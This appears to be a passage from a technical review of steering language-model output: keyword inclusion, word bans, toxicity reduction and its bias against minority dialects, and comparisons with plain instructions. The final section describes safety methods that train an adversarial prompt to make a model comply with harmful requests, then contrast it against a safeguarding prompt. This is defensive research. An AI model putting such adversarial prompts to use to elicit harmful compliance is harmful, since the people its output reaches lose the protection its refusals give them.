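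C BART has a much easier task than BOLT because its input already contains the keywords. It inserts and replaces tokens around them until they form a sentence. Because it doesn't have to search for a way to include the keywords, it takes a twentieth of a second, while BOLT takes almost five minutes. C BART's perplexity is still 694, so a text can contain every required word and read badly.

BOLT included at least one of the four keywords in 99.0% of texts and all four in 26.7%. A single success rate per keyword nearly accounts for both figures. If each keyword had an independent 65% chance of appearing, at least one would appear in 1 − 0.35⁴ = 98.5% of texts, and all four in 0.65⁴ = 17.9%. The observed 26.7% is somewhat higher, as one would expect if one keyword makes related ones more likely. With independent chances, each keyword would need a 97.4% success rate for all four to appear in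 90% of texts.

The ranking also depends on how much a text scores for including a single keyword. Lorandi and Belz's overall score averages the "at least one" rate, the "all four" rate and two versions of coverage. BOLT gets 64.1% on this average, ahead of both instructed models, but it is slightly behind them on the "all four" rate alone.

The low rate for complete lists doesn't contradict the original 100%, because Liu and colleagues didn't report how often their topic texts contained all four keywords. The rate may be low because BOLT stopped at the first keyword, as it did in their topic test. Lorandi and Belz's appendix lists BOLT's learning rate, weight decay, starting option and maximum length, but no stopping rule, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

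The running time suggests that most keyword runs continued to the limit of 100 drafts rather than stopping early. BOLT therefore probably tried to include all four keywords and usually failed.

If so, the closest original result is 99.2% coverage on CommonGen, compared with about 65% in the re-run. The word lists may explain part of the gap. CommonGen's words describe everyday scenes, whereas the re-run could require "torpedo", "headquarters", "infantry" and "battlefield" in a text that begins with "The pizza". The re-run's limit of 50 tokens should have made the task easier, since the original topic test allowed only 20.

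Lorandi and Belz also list a higher learning rate for keywords, 0.4, which is 16 times the 0.025 that Liu and colleagues published, though the higher value may come from the released code. BOLT's optimiser, Adam, moves each tuned bias by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so over 100 steps a bias could move by about 40 instead of 2.5. Biases that large could override GPT-2's own predictions at many positions, which would help explain why perplexity was 1,298 for keywords, compared with 17 for sentiment.

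The high average perplexity, 76 times the figure for sentiment, is probably not due to a few bizarre texts this time. SLOR, which is less sensitive to extremes, fell from 13.2 to 9.1. If the context-free probabilities stayed about the same, that drop corresponds to a rise in perplexity by a factor of about 64, so most of the texts must have become much less probable.

BOLT had the most varied wording, with 94% of its three-word sequences distinct, compared with 45% for C BART. But random combinations of words also rarely repeat, and the other systems' scores come mostly from much larger sets of texts, where repeats are more common.

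### Keywords that fit the sentence

Pynadath and Zhang used keywords to compare BOLT with their own method, DAB, which replaces BOLT's tuned vectors with sampled bias tokens. They first counted texts with at least one keyword, as Liu and colleagues had done, but they object that a text then gets full credit even if the keyword adds nothing to the sentence. One of the BOLT texts they print ends mid-sentence, with a man dreaming that he "would be able to infantry his". They apparently also counted keywords inside longer words, since MuCoLa scored 100% even though one of its texts contains "mass" only as part of "massive".

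They therefore also measured topical similarity, using BertScore to compare each generated text with reference sentences. GPT-4o wrote 30 of these for each keyword, or 120 per topic. BertScore represents every token by a vector that depends on the surrounding words, pairs each token in the generated text with the most similar token in the reference, and averages the similarities. The word "infantry" should score lower when misused than in a sentence about soldiers.

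| System | At least one keyword | BertScore | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MuCoLa | 100% | 0.8083 | 475.3 |
| COLD | 100% | 0.8123 | 242.0 |
| BOLT | 99.1% | 0.8291 | 32.0 |
| BOLT, keywords in prompt | 99.7% | 0.8123 | 38.2 |
| DAB, keywords in prompt | 99.0% | 0.8303 | 23.4 |

COLD and MuCoLa include a keyword every time but stay furthest from the topic, apart from the prompted version of BOLT, which ties with COLD. DAB's lead over BOLT in BertScore is only 0.0012. The reported uncertainty is 0.0003 for each system, so the lead is probably real, but it is about a twentieth of the spread between the best and worst systems. The difference in perplexity is more substantial. (BOLT's own perplexity is higher than the 8.9 in its original test partly because Pynadath and Zhang include the opening in the calculation.)

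Pynadath and Zhang found that DAB did well only when they put an instruction to include the keywords in front of the opening. GPT-2 isn't trained to follow instructions, but it is more likely to use a word that already appears in its context. The same instruction raised BOLT's success rate slightly but made its texts worse. One of the printed BOLT texts contains the phrase "a chapter mass mineral scientist relevant to science", which seems to repeat part of the instruction. Pynadath and Zhang give no figures for DAB without the instruction, so the contribution of the bias tokens alone is unknown. DAB also wrote 200 drafts per text for this task, ten times as many as for sentiment.

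### Guaranteeing a word

Ctrl-G, introduced in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung and colleagues, 2024), prevents a language model from finishing a text without the required words. It needs two components besides the language model.

The first is an automaton, which reads the text token by token and tracks what is still missing. For the phrase "gets cold", it starts in state A, moves to B when it reads "gets", and moves to C if the next word is "cold". Any other word in state B sends it back to A, except another "gets", which leaves it in B. A text is acceptable if the automaton ends in C, which it never leaves. With several keywords, the automaton has to track which ones have appeared, so four one-token keywords need 2⁴ = 16 states, and ten would need 1,024.

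The second component is a hidden Markov model trained on text from the language model, the same kind of stand-in that Weng and colleagues later used to steer broader attributes. It gives the probability of reaching an acceptable state in the tokens that remain. Ctrl-G picks the next token with probability

p(x_t | x_<t, α) ∝ p_LM(x_t | x_<t) · p_HMM(α | x_t, x_<t)

where α is the constraint, p_LM comes from the language model and p_HMM from the hidden Markov model.

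Suppose two tokens remain and "server" is still missing. The language model gives "the" a probability of 30% and "server" 0.1%. The hidden Markov model gives a 1% chance that "server" will follow "the". Multiplying these gives 0.30 × 0.01 = 0.003 for "the" and 0.001 × 1 = 0.001 for "server", so "the" is three times as likely. If Ctrl-G picks "the", every token except "server" has a product of zero at the next step, and the text ends with "the server".

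A simpler program would block only tokens that make success impossible, so the model would write freely until the last moment, when the program would force the keyword in. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a sentence that has to end in "in the park". The blocking program produced "an heavily secured.in the park", while Ctrl-G wrote about a man and a woman walking in the park.

Used with GPT-2 large, Ctrl-G included every concept in 100% of the CommonGen sentences, counting any inflected form, while FUDGE did so in 47.0%. Ctrl-G also reached 100% on 100 examples that the researchers had extended beyond five concepts. They didn't test BOLT, and they didn't report perplexity, so the fluency of BOLT and Ctrl-G on this benchmark can't be compared directly.

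They also applied Ctrl-G to TULU2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and had it continue stories using one to three given phrases. People rated the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which phrases were required. Ctrl-G included the phrases every time, compared with 56% for GPT-4 and 35% for TULU2 with an instruction alone. GPT-4 wrote better, averaging 4.44 against 3.98 for Ctrl-G, but guaranteeing the phrases didn't make TULU2's writing worse, since it averaged only 3.77 with an instruction alone.

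Most of the computation happens before generation. For TULU2, the hidden Markov model had about 2 billion parameters and was trained on 5 million sampled texts. After that, a new list of keywords requires only a new automaton, though the time per token grows with the automaton's size. The method also works only for constraints that an automaton can check, so it can guarantee that a text contains the word "delighted" but not that the text sounds delighted.

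### Current models with keyword instructions

Instructed models have become much better at including keywords. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that GPT-4o included required keywords 98% of the time and avoided forbidden ones 95% of the time when it had no other instruction to follow.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, between 1 and 12 instructions at a time and checked the answers with a program. The models passed 80.1% of the checks for required words and 89.7% of those for a forbidden word. These were among the easier instructions, since the average pass rate across all 36 kinds of instruction was 42.8%.

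The gap between partial and complete success appears here too. With eight instructions, the models followed 40.7% of the individual instructions but all eight in only 5.7% of answers. GPT-5.5, the best of them, followed all its instructions less than half the time once there were seven. Vasileva found that a model's failures were nearly independent of one another, so its chance of complete success is close to the product of the individual chances. (The pooled 5.7% is far above 0.407⁸, or 0.08%, because it mixes strong models with weak ones.)

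Neither study used BOLT's word lists and openings, so we can't use the percentages to rank these models against BOLT. The instructed models in the re-run, Llama 2 and Falcon, are several generations older.

### Banning a word

Keeping a token out of a text is easier than getting one in, because it requires no planning. A program can set the token's logit to minus infinity at every step, which makes its exponential, and therefore its probability, 0. As with any lowered logit, the other tokens become more likely. In the example with "The film was", banning "dull" would raise the probability of "awful" from 7.2% to 15.5%.

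But people usually want to ban words, and one word can correspond to several tokens or token sequences, because versions with a capital letter or a leading space can each have their own token. If "snowing" is split into "snow" and "ing", banning the first token would also remove the word "snow", and banning the second would remove the ending from many other words.

In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of ban using the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using the forbidden words on the card. They tested two open models on 194 Italian cards. One method banned tokens in advance, including every token that begins a forbidden word's stem or starts with the whole stem, which also blocks many allowed words. Another method let the model write freely and checked each word once it was complete. If the word shared a stem with a forbidden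 one, the program went back to the word's first token, banned that token at that position and continued.

The table gives the share of descriptions that broke no rule.

| Model | Instruction only | Tokens banned in advance | Words checked when complete |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 4B | 91.2% | 98.5% | 96.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 97.4% | 92.3% | 87.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without reasoning | 72.2% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

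Without any rule, Gemma avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of descriptions. The bans almost always kept out the words they covered. Nearly all the remaining failures were descriptions that used the target word itself, which the program had not banned.

A model that is banned from using certain words can still convey the idea through synonyms and paraphrases, which is the purpose of Taboo. Candussio and colleagues had Gemma guess the target from its own descriptions and checked whether the target's first token was among its ten most likely guesses. It was for 17.0% of the descriptions written with word-by-word checking, compared with 11.3% of those written with the instruction alone. Both rates are low, but the stricter ban seems to have made the descriptions more informative. That would be a failure for someone who bans words to keep a subject out of a text.

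They also tried to suppress the ideas behind the forbidden words directly. For each word, they found a feature inside Gemma that became active when the model read it, and pushed the model's activations away from these features as it wrote. Only 55.7% of these descriptions followed the rules, and Gemma had the target among its ten guesses for 21.1% of them, more than with either the instruction or word-by-word checking.

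## Do these methods keep toxic language out?

DisCup and BOLT both lower toxicity scores, but neither keeps toxic text out entirely. In the BOLT paper's test, GPT-2 large wrote at least one toxic text in 25 attempts for 31% of openings without steering and 11% with BOLT. The evidence is weaker than for sentiment because Lorandi and Belz didn't test toxicity and the two original papers use different measures. Both papers score toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic service that changes over time and will close at the end of 2026.

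### DisCup on harmless openings

Both teams took their openings from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into an opening and a continuation. Perspective API, run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Researchers usually count a text as toxic if it scores above 0.5.

Zhang and Song trained DisCup's discriminator on about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw competition. They trained the control prompt on 5,000 comments of each kind, then had GPT-2 large continue 10,000 non-toxic openings. The table gives the average toxicity score of the continuations.

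| System | Average toxicity | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PPLM | 0.121 | 48 |
| Plain prompt tuning | 0.108 | 27 |
| GeDi | 0.091 | 57 |
| DExperts | 0.086 | 50 |
| DisCup without unlikelihood | 0.066 | 40 |
| DisCup | 0.064 | 40 |
| FUDGE with DisCup's classifier | 0.062 | 355 |

DisCup's average toxicity is 41% lower than that of plain prompt tuning, which learned only from non-toxic comments. Only FUDGE scored lower, but its perplexity was far higher. The table has no figure for unsteered GPT-2, so it doesn't show how much toxicity any of the systems removed. Zhang and Song's human raters judged only the sentiment texts.

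### Why the penalty adds so little here

Removing the unlikelihood penalty raises DisCup's average only from 0.064 to 0.066, whereas in sentiment steering the penalty added 8 to 15 points of control when the opening had the opposite sentiment to the target. The difference is probably mainly due to the openings, because the penalty has less effect when the unwanted token is less probable. A negative word might have a probability of 30% after a negative opening, but a slur might have only 0.1% after a harmless one, so the penalty's effect on the slur would be 300 times weaker. Often none of the 110 candidates will be toxic, and the penalty will then fall on harmless ones.

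Half of the prompt's training texts were toxic comments, which give the penalty more to act on. But the test used only non-toxic openings, although RealToxicityPrompts also contains more than 20,000 toxic ones. Running DisCup on those, with and without the penalty, would match the opposite-prompt sentiment test more closely.

The average could also hide a useful gain. Suppose harmless texts score 0.06 and toxic ones 0.80. Replacing 27 toxic texts out of 10,000 with harmless ones would lower the average by 0.002, the whole difference between the two versions of DisCup. A slight drop in the scores of thousands of harmless texts would lower it by the same amount.

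### BOLT's scores and its human raters

To test BOLT, Liu and colleagues generated 25 texts for each of 1,000 openings. They averaged the highest toxicity score from each set of 25. They also report the probability that a set contains at least one toxic text.

| System | Average worst score | At least one toxic text | Marked toxic by people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered GPT-2 large | 0.404 | 30.7% | – |
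| COLD | 0.340 | 23.9% | 16.9% |
| MuCoLa | 0.309 | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| BOLT | 0.265 | 11.1% | 15.5% |

BOLT did best on both automatic measures, but human raters found almost no difference between the three steered systems. The sample was small, at 100 texts with two labels each. If that means 100 texts per system, the standard error is nearly 4 points, so the test could not have detected a modest difference. The raters also saw no texts from unsteered GPT-2, so their labels don't show whether BOLT reduced toxicity.

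People also marked far more texts toxic than Perspective did. If every BOLT text had the same chance p of scoring as toxic, then 1 − (1 − p)^25 = 0.111, so p = 0.47%. The human figure is 33 times as high. One possible reason is that the raters compared texts with a shared opening, and some openings are unpleasant in themselves. In one printed example, the opening describes a performer's tirade against a member of his group. Such a shared opening would also make the three systems' figures more similar.

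Other human tests suggest that steering does reduce toxicity. In *MIL-Decoding*, Zhang and Wan (2023) had people rate 300 continuations per system from 0 (non-toxic) to 2 (toxic). Unsteered GPT-2 medium averaged 0.52, PPLM 0.30 and DExperts 0.16. Their own method, which lowers the probability of tokens that a small network classifies as toxic in context, averaged 0.09.

### Average and worst case

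DisCup's toxicity score of 0.064 is an average over all texts, while BOLT's 0.265 averages only the most toxic text of each 25, so the scores don't show that DisCup's texts are four times less toxic.

Suppose one system writes 25 texts that each score 0.08 for toxicity, and another writes 24 that score 0.03 and one that scores 0.93. The second system has the lower average, 0.066, but a much higher worst score. The average describes a typical text, while the worst score is more relevant to someone who will generate many texts and can't check them all. The worst score also tends to rise with the number of texts generated, so it means little unless that number is given.

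Even figures with the same name may not be comparable. Zhang and Wan list an average worst score of 0.81 for GPT-2 and say that 35% of openings led to at least one text scoring 0.5 or more. Under the usual definitions, these figures can't both be right, because even if 35% of openings had a worst score of 1 and the rest had just under 0.5, the average would be below 0.675. So their 0.81 must either measure something else or be wrong.

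Pynadath and Zhang report a second test of BOLT, also with 1,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. BOLT's average worst score was almost the same as in its original test, but its lead over the older systems nearly disappeared.

| System | Worst score, BOLT paper | Worst score, DAB paper | Share toxic, DAB paper |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COLD | 0.340 | 0.266 | 10.2% |
| MuCoLa | 0.309 | 0.269 | 7.6% |
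| BOLT | 0.265 | 0.264 | 6.8% |
| DAB | – | 0.211 | 6.8% |

The DAB paper reports an uncertainty of 0.006 or 0.007 for its worst scores, so BOLT, COLD and MuCoLa are effectively tied. Pynadath and Zhang changed some of the baselines' code to make the conditions consistent, which may explain why COLD and MuCoLa did better than before.

The paper describes the last column as the percentage of all texts that Perspective predicts to be toxic, which is hard to reconcile with the worst scores. If 6.8% of texts were toxic and these were spread evenly across openings, 83% of openings would have at least one toxic text among their 25, and the average worst score would be above 0.41. Either the toxic texts cluster in a few openings, or the column gives the share of openings with at least one toxic text.

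DAB and BOLT have the same share, but DAB has the lower worst score. Pynadath and Zhang conclude that DAB avoids extremely toxic texts, but Perspective's scores don't directly support this. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) explain in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a higher score means the classifier is more certain a text is toxic. The text isn't necessarily more severe, so a mild but obvious swear word can score higher than a veiled threat.

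### A measure that moves

Jigsaw retrains Perspective without always announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The number of openings rated toxic had fallen from 21,744 at the dataset's release in 2020 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper gives 49%). Many of the old scores were mistakes. For example, the score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

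Only 232 openings moved from non-toxic to toxic, so the drift hardly affects Zhang and Song's choice of non-toxic openings. It could affect their comparison with DExperts, because they reused texts that the DExperts team released in 2021 and don't say whether they rescored them. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published texts of another detoxification method, UDDIA, its average worst score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, a 29% drop that is slightly larger than DisCup's 26% lead over DExperts. DisCup's lead over plain prompt tuning is less likely to be affected, because Zhang and Song generated both sets of texts themselves.

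Jigsaw will run Perspective until 31 December 2026 and won't help users move to a replacement, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to score new DisCup or BOLT texts with the tool that produced the published figures.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) archived Perspective API's scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed reference. They also reviewed the alternatives and found none that offers both stable versions and a clear statement of what it measures. Detoxify, the most widely used open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's competition data and so reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change while its name stays the same.

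Hartmann and colleagues also criticise circular evaluation, in which the same source supplies both the training labels and the test, and cite DExperts as an example. DisCup and BOLT have a milder version of this problem. Both learned toxicity from Jigsaw's comment data, and a Jigsaw classifier then scored them, so mistakes shared by the data and the classifier would count as successes.

### What else disappears

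Toxicity classifiers often give high scores to harmless texts that are written in African American English or that mention groups such as gay people or Muslims. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons. Annotators unfamiliar with the dialect mistake it for abuse, and real abuse often targets minorities, so their names appear disproportionately in toxic comments.

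Xu and colleagues applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium, using the same Jigsaw competition data as Zhang and Song, and then measured the model's perplexity on harmless tweets. With PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minorities. Stronger steering widened the gap. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English. That ratio rose to almost 400 with GeDi at its strongest setting.

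Crowdworkers saw the effect in generated text too. All the detoxified models were more likely to change the subject when the opening was in African American English. Xu and colleagues expect steering through prompts to have the same bias, because the bias comes from the labelled data.

Neither the DisCup paper nor the BOLT paper reports testing whether its method suppresses harmless mentions of groups such as gay people, but the way both systems work gives reason for concern. DisCup uses a temperature of 0.01 in its toxicity setting, so if the discriminator scores "gay" 0.05 lower than another candidate word, "gay" gets only 1/148 of that word's weight in the likelihood loss. BOLT stops early only when a sentence's toxicity score falls below 1%, so it would revise a harmless sentence about a gay couple that scored 5%.

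Welbl and colleagues found similar drawbacks when they filtered toxic documents out of the training data for a model with 1.4 billion parameters. The model became worse at predicting all the kinds of text they tested, especially text by or about marginalised groups. In the most strongly filtered model, 30.2% of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Human raters disagreed with most of the high Perspective scores that remained after strong detoxification.

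Even a good classifier would produce such false alarms when toxic text is rare. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic. If a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in that collection, it would mean a chance of about 5% in one where only 2% of texts are toxic. Pushing scores down further in a model that already produces little toxic text may therefore mostly remove harmless text.

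Measuring a model's predictions can also understate what a filter removes. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, the loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/n for a text of n tokens. If a filter discarded 99% of all 100-token texts about women, the model's loss on them would rise by at most 0.046 per token. A bias test for BOLT would therefore need to count the subjects and dialects in its finished texts.

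More recent work finds dialect bias in larger models, though it doesn't establish whether detoxification causes it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters and found that they favoured continuations in Standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises evidence that data filters disproportionately remove text in African American English and that reward models tend to score it lower.

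### How small failure rates add up

A model can have a low average toxicity score and still occasionally produce toxic text. DisCup's average of 0.064 means that at most 12.8% of its texts scored above 0.5, because a larger share would push the average above 0.064 even if every other text scored zero. The true share is probably far smaller, but the average isn't enough to determine how small, or whether the remaining toxic texts contain mild insults or threats.

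BOLT's figures give a better estimate. If every text has the same chance of being toxic, as assumed in the table, the calculated chance is 1.46% without steering and 0.47% with BOLT.

| Texts generated | At least one toxic text, unsteered | At least one toxic text, BOLT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 30.7% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 76.9% | 37.5% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.1% |

BOLT cuts the rate of toxic texts by about two-thirds, but a thousand attempts will still almost certainly produce at least one. A million texts would include, on average, about 4,700 toxic ones with BOLT and 14,600 without it. These totals are more likely to be too low than too high, because some openings are surely riskier than others, and the average rate must then be higher than 0.47% to produce the same 11.1%.

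Severe outputs are rarer and therefore harder to rule out. If one in a hundred of BOLT's toxic texts were a serious threat, a million BOLT texts would contain about 47 serious threats, but a test of 1,000 texts would probably contain none. Even if a test of 10,000 texts found no severe output, the true rate could be as high as 0.03%, or 300 in a million, at the usual 95% confidence level.

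## How do these methods compare with simply instructing a modern model?

DisCup and BOLT steer GPT-2 large, which OpenAI trained only to continue text. If a user types "Write a cheerful sentence about a lake", GPT-2 may well continue with a second writing exercise. Developers now train most language models further on requests and suitable answers, so a user can ask for a positive text. A trained prompt or a search over biases is worth the extra work only if it offers something that a written request doesn't.

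### What each approach requires

A written instruction needs no access to the model's internals, so it can be used with most commercial services, which accept only text. DisCup and BOLT both need that access. The memory and time figures in the table come from the re-run by Lorandi and Belz.

| | Written instruction | DisCup | BOLT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must the model follow instructions? | yes | no | no |
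| Access | text only | gradients in training, input vectors in use | gradients for every text |
| Classifier | none | in training only | for every text, except with keywords |
| Labelled data | none | to train the classifier | to train the classifier |
| Model in the re-run | Llama 2 70B Chat | GPT-2 large | GPT-2 large |
| Memory | 138 GB | 5 GB | 3.7 GB |
| Time per sentiment text | 1.9 s | 0.5 s | 22.8 s |

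Llama could write up to 100 tokens and DisCup only 20, so Llama may have been just as fast per token, though it ran on a more powerful graphics card.

BOLT is hard to use with larger models because its classifier must use the same embedding table as the model it steers. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, considered BOLT for a comparison on 7-billion-parameter models. They found that a fine-tuned copy of Mistral 7B made a reasonable classifier, but they left BOLT out because their machines couldn't hold several models of that size at once. DisCup avoids this problem because no gradient passes through its discriminator. The discriminator only has to score text, so a small classifier can help train a prompt for a large model.

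### A plain request to Llama 2

In the re-run, Lorandi and Belz prompted Llama 2 70B Chat and Falcon 40B Instruct with a single sentence asking for a fluent English text with a given opening and a positive or negative sentiment. They also tried a version with two worked examples. The table adds their results for topic control, where a system has to write about world news, sport, business or science. A system that ignores the request would score 25%.

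| System | Sentiment | Topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DisCup | 91.5% | – |
| GeDi | 91.2% | 84.0% |
| Llama 2, request only | 90.7% | 55.6% |
| Llama 2, with examples | 82.1% | 51.1% |
| Falcon, request only | 79.8% | 45.9% |
| Falcon, with examples | 65.8% | 39.0% |
| BOLT | 63.6% | – |

Llama's 90.7% is effectively a tie with DisCup, since the gap of 0.8 points is smaller than the spread of either system's results.

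The drop with examples is probably due more to the choice of examples than to the technique. For the short openings and the web openings, which carry 70% of the weight, the "positive" example was a sentence about tectonic activity and cooling inside the moon. The "negative" one said that a test article was a quarter the size of a sail that a company planned to fly. Neither expresses any feeling, so a model that imitates them will write neutral prose. The topic test used the same two sentences with the labels "science/technology" and "business", which fit them much better, and the examples lowered Llama's score by 4.5 points instead of 8.6. Falcon shows the same pattern, losing 7 points on the topic test and 14 on the sentiment test.

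Lorandi and Belz conclude that specialised techniques consistently outperform general-purpose models. Their topic results support this, but all three topic classifiers were trained on AG News, a collection of news articles that GeDi's developers also used. A text may therefore score lower just because it doesn't read like a news story. The conclusion is too strong for sentiment, where Llama scored within two points of the best system and well above PPLM and BOLT.

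The comparison also changes both the method and the model, since Llama 2 70B has about 90 times as many weights as GPT-2 large. It shows that DisCup gives the same control of sentiment in a fraction of the memory, which matters to someone who has only a small graphics card. It is of little use to someone who already runs a large model, because nobody tested a DisCup prompt on Llama. Llama 2 also dates from 2023, so its score is a poor guide to how current models handle the same request.

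### Requests and steering on the same model

Ashok and Póczos removed part of this confusion by applying both approaches to the same model. For each task, they took 50 openings, produced one continuation per method, and had three crowdworkers score each text from 1 to 10. The prompt was a plain request such as "Continue the text", followed by an instruction to make the output nontoxic or positive. The first author wrote the human baseline. These are the scores for Mistral 7B Instruct.

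| Method | Non-toxic | Positive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human author | 7.92 | 8.04 |
| Request only | 7.86 | 8.11 |
| Request with two examples | 7.72 | 7.69 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 |

NeuroLogic is a decoding method that tries out a likely continuation for each candidate token and scores the result. The gaps are only about half a point, and with 50 texts per method, any one of them could be partly due to chance. But instructing the model also scored higher than FUDGE and NeuroLogic in the other two model families Ashok and Póczos tested, Falcon and MPT.

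Instructions did worse where a program can check the condition exactly. On the toxicity openings, NeuroLogic produced exactly two sentences every time, while instructing the model worked 92% of the time. Neither method ever produced exactly two verbs. Ashok and Póczos tried prefix-tuning on sentiment and dropped it because it was resource-intensive and worked badly, but they give no figures, so this is weak evidence against trained prompts.

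A larger study compared instructions with fine-tuning and with activation steering, which changes a model's intermediate results as it writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, took 500 concepts for each of four settings, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tested whether each method could get a concept into answers to unrelated requests. They used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points for the concept, for following the original request and for fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean,

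score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/request + 1/fluency)

which is 1.5 for an answer with 2, 2 and 1 points and 0 for any answer with a zero. An answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the question therefore gets nothing.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written prompt | the input | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | activations, by fine-tuning | 0.71 | 0.77 |
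| Full fine-tuning | all weights | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA | weights, by a small trained addition | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | activations | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | activations | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Difference in means subtracts the model's average activations on ordinary texts from those on texts with the concept, and adds the result while the model writes. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into many features, each of which may stand for a concept. (Full fine-tuning covers only 20 concepts.)

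On the smaller model, the written prompt ties with LoReFT. On the larger one, it leads by a wide margin, while most of the other scores hardly change. This is consistent with larger models following instructions better, and it suggests that the gap would be even wider with today's models. The activation methods had an advantage in the test, because Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept, chose the best one on half of the requests, and scored it on the other half. Stronger steering always made the model worse at following the original request.

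In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this result was unfair to sparse autoencoders because the features were poorly labelled. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B by checking which ones became active on forum posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", and chose a separate steering strength for each. The steered model then came close to the LoRA score but still fell short of written prompts. Their test also favours the method somewhat, since it covers only concepts for which they found a well-matched feature.

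They add that the comparison with prompts can seem unfair, because Gemma's developers trained it to follow instructions. This matters to a researcher who wants to know how well a steering method works on its own, but not to a user, because the developers have already done that training.

AxBench only partly answers this question because it includes neither trained prompts nor logit biases, and it tests only how well methods get something into a text. Results might differ for keeping something out, although an instruction also beat activation steering in Candussio and colleagues' Taboo test.

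### Prompts trained to be contrasted

Safety researchers also train prompts to bring out the *unwanted* behaviour, then steer the model away from what it predicts when such a prompt is added before its input.

Niu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding*, trained a prompt of 100 vectors on about 160,000 toxic comments by plain prompt tuning. The model then runs twice at each step, once normally and once with the toxic prompt, and the program combines the two probabilities:

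p_new = p + α · (p − p_toxic)

With α at 5, a word with a probability of 2% normally and 10% after the toxic prompt gets 0.02 − 0.40 = −0.38, which the program sets to zero. A word at 3% normally and 1% after the prompt rises to 13%, and a word that is equally probable in both runs keeps its value. The program then rescales the total to 1. Any unintended habits that the prompt gives the model don't cancel, because only one of the two runs has the prompt, but they do little harm here because the program pushes the text away from them. For example, if the prompt also made the model write about films, this system would avoid films.

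With GPT-2 large, the average worst score in 25 attempts was 0.254, compared with 0.527 for the unsteered model and 0.314 for DExperts, and perplexity rose only from 25.5 to 27.5. However, the baseline figures match those the DExperts team published in 2021, so Perspective's later drift towards lower scores may account for part of the gain. A safer comparison, within Niu and colleagues' own runs, shows a smaller effect, with the worst score falling from 0.311 to 0.258 when α was raised from 1 to 5.

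Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Contrasting Safe and Harmful Distributions*, train both sides of the contrast. Their method, adversarial contrastive decoding, uses a safeguarding prompt that should make the model refuse harmful requests and an adversarial prompt that should make it obey them. The training data come from 100 harmless and 100 harmful requests with three answers each, which ChatGPT sorted into refusals and acceptances. For the safeguarding prompt, the loss has three parts:

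- −log p for each token of a refusal to a harmful request
- −log(1 − p) for each token of an answer that goes along with a harmful request
- −log p for each token of an answer to a harmless request, so that the prompt doesn't teach the model to refuse everything

The middle part is the unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues. The adversarial prompt is trained with the same loss, but with refusals and acceptances swapped. Both prompts start from the embeddings of written instructions, one describing a respectful assistant and the other a harmful one.

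During generation, the model processes the request once with each prompt, and the program subtracts half of one set of logits from the other:

z = z_safe − 0.5 · z_adversarial

Suppose a user requests a threatening letter, and the safeguarding prompt gives "Dear" a logit of 6 and "Sorry" a logit of 5. With that prompt alone, the model would write the letter. If the adversarial prompt gives them logits of 8 and 1, the resulting logits are 2 for "Dear" and 4.5 for "Sorry", so the model refuses.

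When the two prompts give the same logits, the formula halves them. This doesn't matter for Zhang and colleagues, who always pick the top token, but it would flatten the probabilities used for sampling. The printed formula can also favor a bizarre token just because its logit is very low under the adversarial prompt. Niu and colleagues avoid this by considering only tokens that are already probable under the unsteered model.

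### What the contrast gains and costs

The experiments compare these methods directly with written instructions, using the same model with a carefully worded safety instruction as the baseline. ChatGPT judged each model's answers to 500 harmful requests, and the table gives the share it judged harmless. The middle column shows results for the same kind of contrast, but with two written prompts instead of trained ones.

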